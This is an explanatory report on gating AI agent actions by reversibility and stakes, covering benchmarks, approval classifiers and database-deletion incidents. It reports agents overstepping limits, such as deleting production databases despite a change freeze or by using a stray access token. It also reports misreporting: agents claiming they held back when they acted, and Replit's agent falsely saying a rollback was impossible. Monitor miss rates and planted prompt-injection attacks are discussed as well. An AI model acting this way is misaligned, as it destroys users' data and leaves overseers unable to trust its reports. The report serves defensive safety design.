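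The reviewer's rating matched the registry's for 75 tools, was higher for 67 and was lower for six. The reviewer put almost no tools in the restorable class. A gate that requires approval from R2 upwards would stop 85 of the 150 tools under the registry's classes and 117 of the 148 under the reviewer's. The differences came partly from assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change, who could carry out the recovery, and whether to allow for possible failures.

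The reviewer, Sufi, co-wrote the AI-assisted registry and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148 tools, so this was not a test of independent agreement. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that some of the AI's suggestions were wrong. One rated a browser search tool as having no effect, although the tool can save its output to a file. The 50.7% match rate therefore does not measure accuracy, but R1 nearly disappeared, which suggests that this class depends heavily on its assumptions.

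### Models as judges

Zhang and colleagues also tested five models from 2024 or earlier, including versions of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on 209 actions that study participants had recorded because the actions might have consequences. The best score was 58.4% agreement with the annotators' impact level, from a version of GPT-4 that saw the screenshots, the full list of categories and worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. Always answering "moderate" would have scored 49.3%.

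The models often overrated the impact of harmless actions. GPT-4 rated the impact of clearing a calculator's already empty history as "significant", which would mean leaving that action to the user. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may have reacted to the idea of deletion, whether or not there was anything to delete.

Pochampally tested ten newer models on the *DelegationBench* scenarios, five times each. Most scenarios come in pairs that are meant to differ in one feature. For example, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files. In one version the agent proposes to move a thumbnail image to the Trash, which keeps it for 30 days, and in the other it proposes to delete the image permanently. The table compares five of the models with the students' majority answers.

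| Model | Same response as the students | Acted when the students would not | Held back when the students would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4% | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7% | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5% | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1% | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6% | 58.8% | 25.8% |

Nine of the ten models had a higher error rate for acting than for holding back, the opposite of the overcaution in the calculator example. The two studies used different tasks and judges, so their results do not establish a trend.

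High agreement with the students was a poor guide to judgment. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that checks for phrases suggesting missing information and then for 14 risk words. It agreed with the students 69.1% of the time, a higher rate than eight of the ten models. But its decision differed between the two halves of only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models responded in the intended direction in 46% to 71% of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the highest agreement of any model, yet in each of the 12 pairs about stakes, it acted equally often whether a mistake would be more or less serious.

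Making an action irreversible lowered the rate at which the models chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Higher stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference, which is worrying because disclosures are hard to undo.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain, because 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Without those pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's response to higher stakes fell from 42 points to 12, while Claude Opus 4.8's rose to 100. The share of scenarios in which a model chose to act also varied across five equivalent wordings of the question, by 4 to 53 points depending on the model.

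Models did much better when written policies settled each case. Pochampally gave three models such policies, and their accuracy, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, was between 97.3% and 100%. A firm will therefore probably get more consistent decisions from "ask before any deletion that bypasses the Trash" than from "ask before doing anything risky".

### From judging to acting

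A model that would ask permission when someone shows it a proposed action may not ask when it is doing the work itself. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with 15 simulated tools. The models no longer saw a proposed action, but they could always ask the user a question. Every model asked less often than it had when judging proposed actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's fell from 40.0% to 6.7%.

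Little of the drop seems to come from models choosing safer actions that they didn't need to ask about. Models called the tool in question in 60% to 84% of runs, and two reviewers estimated that about 95% of those calls did what the scenario had proposed. The task version also used a different response format and never mentioned permission, so the comparison does not show which difference caused the drop.

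*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for a cause inside three open-weight models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect. Each scenario gave the model a task, some facts and a set of tools. In one version the model judged whether to allow or block a particular tool call, and in the other it chose among several calls. The call being judged was always technically possible but broke a stated policy, for example on consent or approval.

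In 16 of 60 test scenarios, Qwen3-32B correctly judged that a call should be blocked but still gave the call's text a higher probability score than the alternatives. Mistral Small 3.2 did so in 35 scenarios and Gemma 3 27B in all 60. The models did not execute any calls, so these counts don't measure how often they take forbidden actions.

When the models choose a call, their internal states still contain information about which calls are forbidden, so they don't appear to have lost track of the policy. Chen and colleagues trained a simple detector on the models' internal states while they were judging, then applied it to their states while they were choosing. The detector distinguished forbidden calls from permitted ones with scores of 0.76 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

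The models' judgments had little influence on their choices, however. When the researchers altered the internal states in a way that reliably pushed the judgments towards "block", the choices moved only 1% to 4% as far as they did under an alteration designed to change them directly. Adding an outside "block" verdict to the prompt shifted the choices strongly. Chen and colleagues conclude that making models better at recognising unsafe actions may not be enough. A gate avoids this problem because software enforces the verdict whatever the agent chooses.

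*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models with working tools in 42 simulated environments. Each of its 263 task pairs has one task that the agent should complete and a near-copy with a single change that makes completing it wrong, such as a missing detail, conflicting evidence or excessive stakes. An agent scores only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses gets zero.

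Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 59.4%, against an average of 45.7%. The models went ahead 80.6% of the time when that was right, but held back only 59.1% of the time when that was right. On the high-stakes pairs, scores ranged from 6.7% to 53.3%. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this test, and each model attempted each task only once.

The models were no more careful when a task would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that involved changes and 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. A model that completed the proper version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the version where holding back was correct.

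Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little money. In 2.6% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent acted but reported that it had not. Liu and colleagues consider this the most dangerous kind of failure, because the user has no reason to start repairing the damage.

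### Small models trained with declared effects

In EffectWorld, every tool has a declared effect, and Kovalenko and Redchych used these declarations to generate and check training examples for small models. In most versions, the model saw each tool's name, description and inputs, but not its declared effect. It also saw written rules, such as confirming before any irreversible action.

Before training, Qwen3-4B made 94 irreversible calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks. Training eliminated these calls and raised the share of completed tasks from 53% to 99%. The researchers then moved the model to an online shop with 17 tools it had never seen, where the irreversible actions were paying, cancelling and refunding.

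| Version of Qwen3-4B | Shop tasks completed | Unconfirmed irreversible calls in 547 shop tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.4% | 7 |
| Trained on office tasks | 82.6% | 24 |
| Trained with effects shown and some tools renamed | 83.9% | 19 |
| Trained with extra examples of declining unsuitable tools | 73.9% | 64 |
| Trained further to prefer good actions over bad ones | 67.1% | 5 |

Training made the model better at shopping but less careful. Kovalenko and Redchych think it had learned to confirm before using tools with particular names, rather than before any irreversible action. They tried to fix this by showing the model the tools' effects and varying their names. Unconfirmed calls fell from 24 to 19, but the drop could be due to chance. The version that made only five unconfirmed calls also completed far fewer tasks.

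Three other small models showed the same pattern. Each made one or two unconfirmed irreversible calls in the shop before training, and they made 45, 6 and 39 afterwards. The counts before training were low partly because the untrained models failed most of their tasks and so had fewer chances to make such a call.

These results support having the gate check a tool's declared effects instead of relying on the model's recall of them. If a new refund tool is correctly declared "destructive", the gate will require confirmation the first time the agent calls it.

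### Classifiers in coding tools

Some coding tools now use a second model, called a classifier, to decide whether an agent's tool call may run. Cursor's classifier weighs the possible consequences of an action against what the user asked for. It can open files before deciding, since a command that runs a script, for instance, may be safe or unsafe depending on the script's contents.

*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes tests of Cursor's classifier on 6,122 labelled examples from internal use, plus invented dangerous cases. When they ran the same cases repeatedly, some verdicts "flapped": six runs might allow an action and four block it. They usually traced this to an unclear policy or prompt. Flapping is a risk because an agent may try again after a block. If each verdict were independent, an action with a 60% chance of approval would get through within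 three attempts 94% of the time.

The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak do not report how many of those blocks were correct or how many dangerous actions got through.

Anthropic has published error rates for auto mode, the equivalent feature in Claude Code. It built auto mode because users were approving 93% of permission prompts, according to its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). The classifier is meant to catch "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user intended. Anthropic reports that agents have deleted a code project's remote branches after misreading an instruction, and have tried to restructure a live database.

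Auto mode checks calls in two stages. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* describes the first as a fast filter that prefers to block too much. Only the calls it flags go to a slower check that reasons about them. gu-log (2026) gives the error rates after each stage:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
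| 52 real overeager actions | Action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented data leaks | Leak missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the calls that the first stage flagged, and it can clear them, so it reduces false alarms but adds misses. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

A false alarm rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but nearly all calls are harmless, so even a small share of them is a large number. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 calls, of which 100 are overeager:

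| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager calls blocked | 93 | 83 |
| Harmless calls blocked | 8,492 | 400 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1% | 17% |

Even with both stages, about five out of six blocks are false alarms. If every block produced a prompt, users would soon learn that the prompts were usually wrong. With 1,000 overeager calls instead of 100, the same classifier would be right in 68% of its blocks, so how far a user should trust a warning depends on how common overeager calls are as well as on the classifier's error rates. If false alarms occur independently, a job with 200 harmless calls has a 55% chance of at least one. Cursor reduces interruptions by sending the reason for a block back to the agent, which can often find a safer way to continue without involving the user.

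People reviewing commands can miss many dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced the new default in August 2026. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports a comparison on 1,053 dangerous commands in which human testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. These figures cover only dangerous commands, so they can't be used to compare false alarms.

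The classifier did much worse in a separate test on deliberately ambiguous tasks. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, it missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 that did not (19.8%). The test placed items the agent was allowed to change next to similar items it wasn't allowed to change, so the classifier had to work out which ones the user meant. Anthropic's 52 actions came from real use and were probably easier to recognise. A firm with dozens of similarly named client folders should expect the classifier to miss more than 17% of unauthorised actions.

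## When the same action carries different stakes

The most important fact about a call to delete a client folder is which folder the user meant, and the call doesn't contain it. Many other facts that can change an action's class are also missing from the tool's name, and often from the call itself.

### What can change the class

| What differs | Action | Low class | High class |
|---|---|---|---|
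| Arguments | Giving an account a role | A role that can read bills | A role that controls everything |
| Environment | Clearing a database | A test copy | The production database |
| Recipient | Pushing code to a repository | The team's private one | A public one |
| Timing | Resetting a code project | Everyone has committed their work | Someone has uncommitted changes |
| Earlier reads | Opening a web page | The agent has read nothing private | The agent has just read a client's file |
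| Repetition | Placing a $50,000 order | It is the only one that day | It is one of fifty |

In Anthropic's experience with auto mode, Claude chose a role with full control of the account when someone asked it for read-only access to billing. The auto mode classifier now checks whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted, and it receives the project's current state before a command that could discard uncommitted work.

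What an agent has already read can raise the stakes of its next action, because two steps that are harmless separately can together leak data. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a security layer for agents' tools, can block network access after an agent has read sensitive local data, even if the agent has permission for each step. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) recommends judging a pending action by its target, content, channel, session history, governing policy and the origin of its data. Even these criteria could miss cumulative effects across several agents.

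### Why a label on the tool is not enough

Some schemes still give each tool a single risk level. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026), for example, rates read-only tools as low risk and tools that send, delete, share, pay or update as medium or high. With only one level for the push tool, a designer must either rate it for its worst use and interrupt every routine push, or rate it for its typical use and let the leak through.

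This choice remains even with better labelling. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), which found errors in Kovalenko and Redchych's hand-written labels, sorts 128 simulated functions into reads and writes by running them and comparing the state before and after. People decide only which writes count as destructive. But each function still gets one label, and the experiment can only find effects that occur in the states tested. *CAREFUL-Bench* labelled one function a read because all 82 calls to it failed, so it never changed anything.

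Checking the arguments helps, but software can misclassify those too. In SQL, `SELECT name FROM clients WHERE id = 42` reads one client's name. The query `SELECT close_account(42)` starts with the same word but calls a function that could delete the client's records. A gate that allows every query beginning with SELECT would allow both.

Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify a tool call by the broadest action the tool can perform, and lower the class only when the arguments match a narrow form the designer has declared safe. The absence of words like DELETE is not enough to lower it. A firm can add stronger protection by running such queries in a read-only transaction, where the database refuses changes to its ordinary tables even when a function makes them.

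### Many permitted actions can exceed a limit together

Inspecting a single call cannot show how many others like it have already run. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents, each able to place orders of up to $50,000. The company was willing to risk $250,000 a day in unrecoverable losses. A sudden price alert then gave every agent a reason to buy at once.

Every order was within its own limit, yet the company exceeded the shared limit in all 300 simulated runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. Ten agents stayed within the shared limit, while a thousand exceeded it by a factor of 48. These multiples depend on the invented prices and order rates, but no limit per order can cap the total if the number of orders can grow.

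The proposed remedy is a running account for the whole company. Before each order, software outside the agents' control charges the account 52% of the order's value, a deliberately high estimate of what the company could fail to recover. A $15,000 order uses $7,800 of the $250,000 budget, so the software would allow 32 such orders and refuse the next. The company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, so it would lose about $120,000 on those 32 orders. None of the 300 runs exceeded the limit with this account in place.

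The account also helps protect against attackers who split a large transfer into small orders. When an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer this way, all of it got past the individual limits, but only $459,000 got past the shared budget. Stopping the agents once losses reach the limit works less well, because the orders have already gone out. When losses were noticed late, they reached 2.2 times the limit under this method.

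The budget admitted only 14% of the orders that followed the alert, and some of the rest may have been good purchases. It also relies on correct charges. If someone records a non-refundable contract as refundable, the account will show more room than the company has.

### A gate that tracks earlier reads

Waghmare and Sufi tested a gate that tracks what an agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, the gate treats every later call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the designer has approved the destination. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, from two public benchmarks. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in the material the agent read. The other 1,209 were harmless.

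The attack succeeded in 47 runs. In 29 of these, Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action that served the attacker, and they counted how many of those actions each gate would have held for approval.

| Gate | Harmful actions held, of 29 | Approval requests in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Holds only high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 |
| Holds calls that write (plain read or write rule) | 18 | 1,895 |
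| Tracks earlier reads | 29 | 1,904 |
| Tracks earlier reads, but treats opening a web page as an ordinary read | 18 | 1,891 |

A request for a web page can carry private data in its address, so web retrieval can be treated as a channel for disclosure. All 11 extra cases depend on this assumption. Without it, tracking earlier reads holds no more of the harmful actions than the plain rule, as the last row shows.

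The net increase of nine requests was spread unevenly across the 1,209 harmless runs. In the 1,112 that came from a customer service benchmark, the two gates made the same number of requests. All 11 extra harmful actions came from a simulated Slack workspace, where agents read messages, browse and post. In the 21 harmless runs there, requests rose from 34 to 47, or by 38%. Requests fell by four in a set of office tasks, which leaves the net increase of nine. A firm whose agents both browse and send messages should plan for an increase much closer to 38% than to the overall 0.5%, although 21 runs give only a rough estimate.

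This was a replay, so it does not show that the gate prevented any harm. The 29 cases also leave out 18 successful attacks in which the harmful action could not be identified.

### The production database that became a scratch copy

In late July 2026 a developer let Claude Opus 5 work directly on the live database of a personal website. The developer reported on Reddit that the whole database was lost within ten minutes of first trying Claude Code. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) reproduces the opening of the post.

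SecurityLab's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026) retells the post in more detail. The developer was reworking the site's comparison pages and had allowed the agent to run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing databases, to run `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure.

To make the comparison, Prisma can use a "shadow database", a scratch copy in which it replays all past changes to the structure. In Prisma's own account, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) explains that the tool wipes this database at the start of every run without asking. The agent had given the live database's address as the address of the shadow database.

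Prisma wiped all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. It then began to rebuild them from an outdated set of changes that left out two of them. The agent stopped to check for damage, told the developer that the database was gone, and took the blame. Backups and other sources held most of the content, but the developer had to rebuild part of the site.

Three facts would have put the command in a higher class:

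- **Prisma wipes whatever database it receives as the shadow.** Prisma's documentation warns against using the same address for both databases. The published accounts do not establish whether the agent had read it.
- **The address belonged to the live database.** The agent was already working on that database and supplied the address itself. Comparing it with the site's main database address would have revealed the mistake.
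- **The tables held real data.** The agent had access and could have counted the rows first.

The agent therefore already had the second fact and could have looked up the other two. More access to information would not have helped unless something made the agent, or a gate, check that information. A gate that judged commands by name would probably have let a "diff" run.

Madden blames the tool rather than the agent for such losses. Prisma 8 no longer needs a shadow database, so there is no longer a scratch database whose address could be set incorrectly. It also runs a migration, a planned change to a database's structure, only if the database is at the version the migration starts from. That check cannot distinguish a test copy from a production database at the same version, but confusing the two would then apply one planned change instead of erasing everything.

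Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports a similar mix-up, in which the model mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup. Anthropic lists mistaking a shared resource for a test resource among the main reasons agents take dangerous actions.

Mentioning production in the instructions may not make an agent more careful. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of model and coding tool on 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. The study varied the wording of the instructions but kept the environment fixed. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction placed the task in a contained setting, and in 64.0% when it placed the task on a shared or production system.

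Naming the target made far more difference. When the instruction identified exactly one object, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", they did so in only 8.6%. The agents ran without confirmation prompts and mostly used small models, so stronger models may do better. Still, "delete the branch `test-login-2`" is a safer instruction than "delete the old branch, and be careful because this is production".

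### The case for fixed classes

Under a fixed classification, the same call is always treated the same way. Before deployment, a firm can list what its agent may do unattended, and after an accident an auditor can find the rule that allowed the call. An attacker cannot obtain an exception by persuasion, and a model update does not change the rule. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, goes further by calculating each tool's tier from the kinds of effect the tool can have, so the tier does not depend on the tool's own safety label.

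Predictable rules can still be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi's rules gave the expected class in all 738 checks, but the researchers had derived the expected classes from the rules themselves.

Conservative classes also become less effective when people bypass the prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands skip the prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code to run. If a firm sets every class high, people may bypass so many prompts that hardly anyone checks the agent.

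### The case for judging each call in context

The strongest evidence for judging actions in context comes from commands that look identical but have different effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which is meant to delete old build files and rebuild a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it could remove only the build folder in one project but the source code and its history in another.

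Their system, Caper, runs each command before deciding whether to accept it:

1. It saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace.
2. It runs the command there with network access switched off, and records what changes.
3. It gives a second model a short report of the changes, attempted connections and any secrets the command read.
4. If that model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

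Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks in which a project's own tool secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. They paired each task with a safe version that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. They then varied the information given to the approving model.

| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | None |
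| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the effects observed | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Only the command and the effects observed | 1.0% | 0% |

An approver that read only the conversation reduced harm, but it also blocked most of the safe tasks. Observing the effects of actions reduced both harm and the blocking of safe tasks. Once the approver had seen the effects, also reading the conversation didn't help in these tasks, probably because deleting a protected file was wrong in every dangerous one. The conversation should matter more when the same deletion could be what the user wanted.

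Existing approval systems did poorly on these tasks. Of the dangerous tasks, 69.6% ended in harm with a checker based mainly on fixed rules and 62.7% with Claude Code's auto mode. The tasks were designed to hide harm from anyone who reads only the command, so these figures exaggerate the gap in ordinary work. On a broader set of 682 tasks that Wu and colleagues did not design, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% without any approval.

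Caper's method works only inside the workspace, because restoring a snapshot can't undo an email to a client or a payment to a stranger. In the July case, the rehearsal would have failed to reach the live database, so the data would have been safe. The report would have shown a "diff" trying to connect to the database, but not that it was about to erase the data. A malicious program might also run harmlessly during the rehearsal and do its damage later, which Wu and colleagues did not test.

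### Where combining them helps

The evidence favours contextual judgement when software can check the relevant facts, and fixed classes when it can't. Caper's results support the first claim, and auto mode's mistakes support the second. Anthropic found that in most of the dangerous actions its classifier missed, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A fixed rule requiring explicit approval for such overwrites would remove the need to interpret the phrase.

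Ordinary software can check some of an action's context without a model's judgment. It can look up whether a repository is public, whether two database addresses match, whether a project has uncommitted changes and how much the agents have spent today. A gate that applies fixed rules to these facts and records them with each decision is nearly as easy to audit as a list of tool names.

Auto mode already combines the two approaches. The agent can read files and edit them inside the project without the classifier's approval, but the classifier should never let it send secrets outside. The classifier evaluates most actions between these extremes. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, a person decides.

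The gate should raise an action's class on suspicion alone but lower it only on a verified fact. If the accountancy firm's assistant tries to delete a client folder, the gate could hold the call until it confirms that a restorable copy exists and that the client is on the list of former clients. The assistant's belief that the folder is a test copy should not count as verification. No such check can make an email or a payment to a new recipient reversible, so these actions should keep their fixed class unless a person has approved that kind of message or payment in advance.

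## Actions that destroy the means of recovery

Checking for a restorable copy protects the accountancy firm's client folders only while that copy exists. An agent that can delete folders can often delete backups too, and people may not notice because the original files are still there. The harm comes later, when somebody makes an ordinary mistake and can no longer undo it.

### Harmless-looking actions with delayed losses

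| Action | What usually keeps working | What may become unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting backups or snapshots | The live data | Any later deletion or corruption of that data |
| Shortening how long backups are kept | The live data and the newest backups | Errors that people notice after the new limit |
| Erasing version history | The current version of each file | Bad edits already in that version |
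| Destroying an encryption key | Everything that doesn't use the key | Every copy encrypted with it, backups included |
| Removing the last administrator | Everyone's ordinary access | Anything that only an administrator can restore |
| Switching off logs | All normal work | Mistakes that nobody can trace without a record |

Some of these actions can cause permanent loss even though the setting they change can be restored exactly. If an agent cuts the retention period for backups from 30 days to 7, anyone with the right access can set it back to 30. By then the system may have deleted every backup more than a week old, and restoring the setting does not recover them. A designer who checked only whether the setting could be restored would let the agent make this change unattended.

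The safer rule is to give an action that destroys a means of recovery the class of the worst loss it makes unrecoverable, even if the action has no immediate effect. This extends Waghmare and Sufi's rule, which gives a call the class of its worst effect, to losses that have not happened yet. To apply it, a designer lists the losses that people could recover from before the action and works out how recoverable each would be afterwards. Deleting one of several independent, working backups of the same state leaves every loss as recoverable as before. Deleting the only backup makes the loss of the database irreversible, so the deletion is classed as irreversible too. Removing the last administrator is classed as costly to reverse if the software company can verify the owner and appoint a new administrator, and as irreversible if nobody can.

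The stakes of destroying a means of recovery also depend on what it protects. A backup file may not be needed today, but deleting it puts whatever it protects at risk.

### One database and one backup

Suppose the firm has one database and one backup, made last night. Retyping today's entries would cost $400. Rebuilding the whole database from paper files and bank statements would cost $100,000.

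| What the agent deletes | State after the first deletion | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| The database only | The firm can restore last night's copy | $400 |
| The backup only | Everything works | Nothing yet |
| The database, then the backup | The firm can restore last night's copy | $100,000 |
| The backup, then the database | Everything works | $100,000 |

If an agent deletes a database and its only backup, the data is lost in either order, but the order changes which deletion looks dangerous. With fixed labels, both deletions might run in either order, because deleting the database is considered recoverable while a backup exists, and deleting the backup harms no live data. A gate that checks the current state before each call would hold the second deletion, because only one copy is left at that point.

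That gate would still let the agent delete the backup first, and the database could then be lost in a way the gate doesn't cover, such as a disk failure or an employee deleting it by hand. If the chance of losing the database is 1 in 10,000 on any day, each day without a backup costs the firm $10 in expected loss. If nobody notices the missing backup for a year, the chance of losing everything is about 3.6%, for an expected loss of nearly $3,600. Reviewing the backup's deletion would have cost $2.

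If an agent deletes a backup, making a new one tonight restores most of the lost protection. But if someone corrupted a client's records this morning, the new backup will contain the corrupted version, and the agent will have deleted the only clean copy.

A gate also gets no chance to stop the second deletion if a single call removes both copies.

### PocketOS, April 2026

On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* is the account from Railway, the hosting company.

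The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a problem with a credential. It decided to fix this by deleting a Railway storage volume, which held the live database. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one deletion request, which Railway's system carried out without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

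The two accounts agree on the request but not on everything around it:

| | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The credential | A Railway token made for managing web domains, with power over everything | A Railway token for the whole account, the broadest kind |
| Whether it could have been narrower | No | Yes, but the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious |
| The backups | Deleted, because Railway stored them in the same volume | Made to look unavailable in the dashboard; Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters |
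| The recovery | At first, only a backup three months old | All the data |

The disagreement about tokens matters less than it seems, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited in where they work, for example to one project, but not in what they can do there. A token limited to PocketOS's production project might still have been able to delete the production volume.

Later retellings have changed the story. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found an AWS key, deleted the database and then looked for the backups. According to both first-hand accounts, however, the key was Railway's, and a single request deleted the volume and removed the customer's access to the backups. Nothing in either account suggests that the agent intended to destroy the backups.

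On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter but no record of who they were. Crane restored the three-month-old backup and spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said publicly that this took 30 minutes, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). That counts only the time after the two got in touch on Sunday, and the companies had been without their data for about two days.

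"Irreversible" was the right class for a gate to give the deletion, even though the recovery proved it wrong, because on the Friday neither the agent nor Crane had any grounds to count on a rescue. Railway's deletion command had no undo, and 11 days earlier a Railway employee had told another customer, in *Postgress volume lost*, that deletion was immediate and permanent. Either support staff didn't know about the offsite copies or they didn't normally offer them. Another customer, docrocket-mad, has since cited the PocketOS case to ask for the same help, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*.

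Railway now delays deletions through this command by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did. That would have given PocketOS more than enough time, since Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. It would help less if a firm lost only its backups, because people notice a missing database almost at once but may not look for a backup until they need it. Deleted backups therefore need a much longer recovery window than deleted data. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too, but Abdelwahab does not say for how long.

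### The Swedish television season, October 2026

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted everything on the server holding a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, after a production company gave it access. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) attributes the claim to unnamed sources. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but knew nothing of an agent, so the case may not have involved one.

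TV4 then investigated and found that a person had deleted the season by mistake, that no AI was involved and that a backup had failed, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). TV4 and the production company both have an interest in how the story looks, but a named executive describing an investigation is better evidence than anonymous sources.

The deletion destroyed the editing, which Aftonbladet's sources put at many hundreds of days of work. The raw footage survives, so editors can cut the season again, but the premiere has moved from November 22 to 2027. Reversing the deletion is therefore slow and laborious, whereas a working backup would have made it a minor nuisance.

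The story has been only partly corrected. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives TV4's explanation in the line under its headline, but the article itself still blames an agent.

### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

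The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's July 19 post saying that the rollback had worked. Replit had already documented that a rollback covers database changes, as The Stack points out, so the agent could have looked it up.

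Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune credits Lemkin, while an article quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Both may be true, since Lemkin used Replit's rollback feature.

An owner who wrongly believes that data is gone may lose it for good by giving up the search, overwriting what remains while starting again, or letting the recovery window close. Wrongly believing that data can be restored is more dangerous before an action than after it, because a person who hears "we can always restore it" is likely to approve. An approval gate should therefore not accept the requesting agent's claim that data can or cannot be recovered. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, similarly concluded that firms need recovery procedures they have verified without relying on the AI. Lemkin told Fortune that he would challenge the agent's claim next time.

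People can make this mistake too. The Railway employee who said "permanent" may have been wrong about the other customer's volume. After any serious deletion, the owner should stop the agent, pause automatic clean-up and ask the hosting company what copies it holds, whatever anyone has said about the chances of recovery.

### What a better class could have prevented

At PocketOS, the agent's request deleted the database and, as far as the customer could tell, its backups. Classifying that request as irreversible might have stopped it, but only if it had to pass through a gate, and the agent sent it straight to Railway from a command line. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule against destructive Git commands. Deleting a volume over the web is not a Git command, so a gate built from that rule would not have blocked it. A model's explanation after the event is also weak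 evidence of why it acted.

Storing backups with the data they protect is a design flaw, and a script or a tired employee could have triggered the loss as easily as an agent. Keeping copies in several places does not help if one command can delete them all. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted a large Australian fund's systems, and copies in another region did not help, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). A backup with a different company saved the fund's data. The useful test is whether any single credential can delete both the data and its last backup.

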